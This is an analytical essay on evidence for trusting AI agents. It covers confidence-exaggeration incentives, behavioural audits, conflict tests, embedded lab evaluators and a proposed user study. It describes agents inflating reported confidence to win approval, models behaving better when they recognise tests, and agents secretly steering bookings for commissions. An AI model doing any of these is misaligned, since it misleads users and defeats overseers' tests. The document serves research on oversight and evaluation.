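Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show why this can spoil the figure. They consider an agent whose training rewards accurate confidence and also rewards acting without human help. In a simple version of their model, the agent's reward is

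reward = −c(r − p)² + a if the user approves

reward = −c(r − p)² if she does not

where p is the true chance of success, r is the confidence the agent reports, c is the weight on accurate reporting and a is the value of being allowed to act. Without a, the agent does best by reporting r = p. Suppose that c is 1, a is 0.1 and the user approves anything at 90 per cent or above.

| True chance of success | Penalty for reporting 90% | Reward for approval | Most rewarding report |
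|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 95%, which already wins approval |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 50%, which means no approval |

Exaggerating earns the agent more reward whenever a is greater than c(0.9 − p)², which here covers true chances of success between about 58 and 90 per cent. The user would see a series of actions all reported at 90 per cent, some of which had little better than an even chance of success. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive her, because training reinforces whichever report earns the most reward.

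Lovén and colleagues prove that such an agent cannot be as helpful, as well calibrated and as autonomous as possible at once if it can't do some tasks reliably. It can stay calibrated by asking permission, which reduces its autonomy, or by choosing safer actions, which makes it less helpful. Their experiment with 540 configurations supported the predictions, as did a replication on two more families of open-weight models. Slight exaggeration is also hard to detect, because halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

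The proof applies where training rewards approval or autonomy. A company selling autonomous agents has some reason to train them this way, but the proof does not show that any agent on sale exaggerates. One remedy in the paper is to separate roles. A firm could, for example, take its confidence estimates from a different program that is not rewarded for approval. But even an honest estimate that a booking is valid would reveal nothing about agent B's commissions.

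### Evidence about an agent's aims

In a behavioural audit, testers put a model in many situations and look for conduct such as deception. According to METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, the company's evidence includes an alignment audit, the behaviour of models already in use, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw. These trials can show whether an audit would find a known flaw, much as planted errors show whether a user would notice them.

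An audit can prove that a model behaves badly in some situation. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations the testers thought of. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour as serious as the 2026 break-ins. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) names this as one of three limits of testing only the finished model. The cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Manzini and colleagues mention as a case of betrayed customers, similarly ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. The reasoning models write out before they act is also becoming weaker evidence of their aims.

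A conflict test is a narrower test in which the user's interest and some other incentive favor different actions. Højmark and colleagues set up such a conflict by teaching models that graders and users wanted different things. For booking agents, a tester could offer two flights that differ only in price and airline, and tell the agent that the more expensive airline pays a commission. The tester would then repeat the search with the commission moved to the cheaper airline. A careless agent would make the same mistakes in both searches, while an agent that steers users for commissions would favor whichever airline pays one.

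Suppose the user again thinks the odds are four to one that her agent serves her. Suppose also that a loyal agent always passes these tests, while a steering agent fails each one 30 per cent of the time. If her agent passes 20 tests, the odds that it is loyal rise to about 5,000 to one, because a steering agent would pass all 20 less than one time in a thousand. But if one steering agent in ten can recognise a test and behave well in it, the odds rise only to about 40 to one. Passing another thousand tests would hardly raise them further, because the steering agents that recognise tests would pass those too.

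Conflict tests are therefore the best evidence of how an agent responds to an incentive the tester knows about, as long as the agent cannot tell it is being tested. They do not cover other incentives, so an agent that passed every test about airlines could still steer its users' hotel bookings.

Developers' own assessments draw on evidence that outsiders rarely have, such as training records and millions of transcripts. But the developer chooses what to test and what to publish, and profits from a good result. Outside review helps with this. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and gave readers of the public version a second opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable.

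### Design, organisation and third parties

Few users could run any of these tests. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels, and argue that none is enough alone.

| Level | Evidence | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the assistant | Tests during development, studies of how people use it, monitoring after release | Nobody can foresee every way a complex system will behave once many people use it |
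| The developer's practices | Documented claims that others could disprove, internal review, testing teams independent of the builders | The developer has commercial goals of its own and good reasons to keep some information secret |
| Third-party governance | Regulators, outside auditors, professional bodies, ways for users to get redress | Several companies may share responsibility for one assistant |

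Manzini and colleagues add that good evidence reduces the need for trust. A patient who knows nothing about her surgeon's character can still have confidence in the hospital because of licences and laws. Similarly, a traveller does not need to judge a developer's motives if an auditor has read its contracts with airlines and a regulator can fine it for hiding a commission. Some uncertainty remains with any complex agent, so Manzini and colleagues call such documentation a signal of trustworthiness, not proof.

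Agent B's failure lies mainly in its developer's practices. The developer could easily publish an ethical charter, but letting an auditor read its contracts would expose the commissions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evidence about some of the largest developers improved in 2026. In a pilot early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

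Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement. Six METR staff now have access much like that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

That right soon proved valuable. In November, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers know that they have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

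OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

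Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that assessors' work is narrow in scope and that they cannot read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before they talk substantively with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

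Both programmes are voluntary. Anthropic itself says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent, but an evaluator who works inside a company depends on it for access. A legal right of entry, like a bank examiner's, would remove much of that dependence.

The programmes also don't cover most agents. Agent B's developer might be a small travel company that builds on a large developer's model. Even if embedded evaluators found that model well aligned, the travel company could still instruct it to favour one airline.

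### Comparing trust with a machine estimate

If researchers had a sound measure of an agent, they could compare it with the user's trust while she worked. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, and the researchers logged 144 steps. At each step the program calculated

gap = estimate of the user's trust − estimate of the machine's trustworthiness

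with both estimates between 0 and 1. The user's estimate came mostly from whether she accepted the chatbot's answers, and partly from her ratings. The machine's estimate changed when a hidden observer recorded a good or bad event, such as a flaw that the observer had planted. A gap above a small threshold counted as over-trust, and an equally large negative gap as under-trust.

Ding and colleagues set the machine's initial estimate at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The participants' initial trust, calculated from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, with an average of 0.658. The program therefore classified all 15 people as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. Its standard message to under-trusting users was that the system performs well in general and that they could rely on it.

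That advice could easily have been wrong. If the chatbot were right on only 55 per cent of the legal tasks, a user whose trust was 0.658 would already have trusted it too much, and the program would have encouraged her to trust it more. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting estimate should come from performance on the same kind of task, or that the program should give no verdict until it has enough evidence.

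In 16 of the 25 cases in the logs where the observer recorded that the chatbot had got worse, the user's estimated trust did not change. Under the causal test, this suggests unwarranted trust, but only weakly, because the observer's labels were judgments rather than measurements of the answers, and the formulas that turned them into scores were rules of thumb. Ding and colleagues also present the study as a test of their program, not of its users.

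They also found that if one score measures how trustworthy a chatbot is and another measures how much a user trusts it, the gap between the scores does not show what caused it. A single score can't record that the chatbot reasons well but cites poor sources, or that the user trusts its reasoning but not its sources.

### A study with four agents

A better study would vary competence and alignment separately and ask users about each. It would need four booking agents. A and B are the agents described earlier. C is as loyal as A but makes more visible errors. D makes as many errors as C and steers at the same rate as B. The researchers would first measure each agent on several hundred bookings, including conflict tests, and then randomly assign each participant to one agent.

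After 20 trips, each participant predicts how many of the agent's next 100 bookings will be valid and how many out of 100 valid bookings will be free of steering. The researchers pay more for accurate predictions. Half of the participants see only their own bookings, and the other half also read an independent audit that compared the agent's choices with the other fares on sale. The numbers below are invented to illustrate warranted trust.

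| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence: valid bookings per 100** | | | | |
| Measured | 95 | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| Users expect, in both groups | 94 | 94 | 72 | 71 |
| **Alignment: valid bookings free of steering, per 100** | | | | |
| Measured | 100 | 68 | 100 | 68 |
| Users expect, from bookings alone | 92 | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| Users expect, with the audit | 97 | 70 | 96 | 71 |

Trust in competence is warranted in both groups, because it falls by more than 20 points when the agent makes more errors and ends close to the measured level. Among people who saw only their bookings, trust in alignment is unwarranted, because it is the same for A and B. It is also seven points higher for the more competent agents, although they are no more loyal, so these users took skill as a sign of good faith.

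With the audit, trust in alignment falls by 27 points between A and B and by 25 between C and D, compared with a true difference of 32. This trust is warranted because it no longer depends on competence and is close to the true level.

The separate answers matter even when users are well informed. If the researchers averaged each informed user's two predictions, B would score 82 and C would score 84. The scores are almost equal, but a user should check C's dates and B's prices.

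The study could also include people who use B and see a seal of approval that its developer bought without an audit. If they trusted B as much as informed users trusted A, the seal alone would be enough to win trust, and real audits would need protection against imitation.

### Cost, ethics and realism

Four agents and two kinds of information make eight groups. Paying 100 people in each group $15 for an hour would cost $12,000 before bonuses. If predictions within a group had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about seven points, small enough to detect a fall of 27 points but not one of five. Measuring the agents would cost more, because a new version of the underlying model could change both their skill and their loyalty, and the researchers would have to test them again.

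The study poses an ethical problem because B and D work against people who have not agreed to it. The researchers could have participants spend the study's money on simulated trips, ensure that steering does not reduce anyone's pay, and explain everything afterwards. They would still have to decide what to tell participants at the start. Warning them that some agents take commissions would be more honest, but it would make them more suspicious than ordinary customers. Manzini and colleagues also warn that developers could use research on how people come to trust AI to win trust they do not deserve. A study showing which audit summaries people believe, for example, would also be useful to B's developer.

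The hardest objection to meet is that the study would be unrealistic. The researchers would create B's disloyalty with an instruction, so they would know where to look for it. A model that had picked up an unwanted aim in training might act on it only in rare situations, and nobody could fill in its measured row with any confidence. Participants would also use their agent for only an hour, which is too short for habit to form. The study could show whether people's trust follows good evidence about alignment when it exists, but researchers would still need the audits and conflict tests to produce that evidence for agents on sale.
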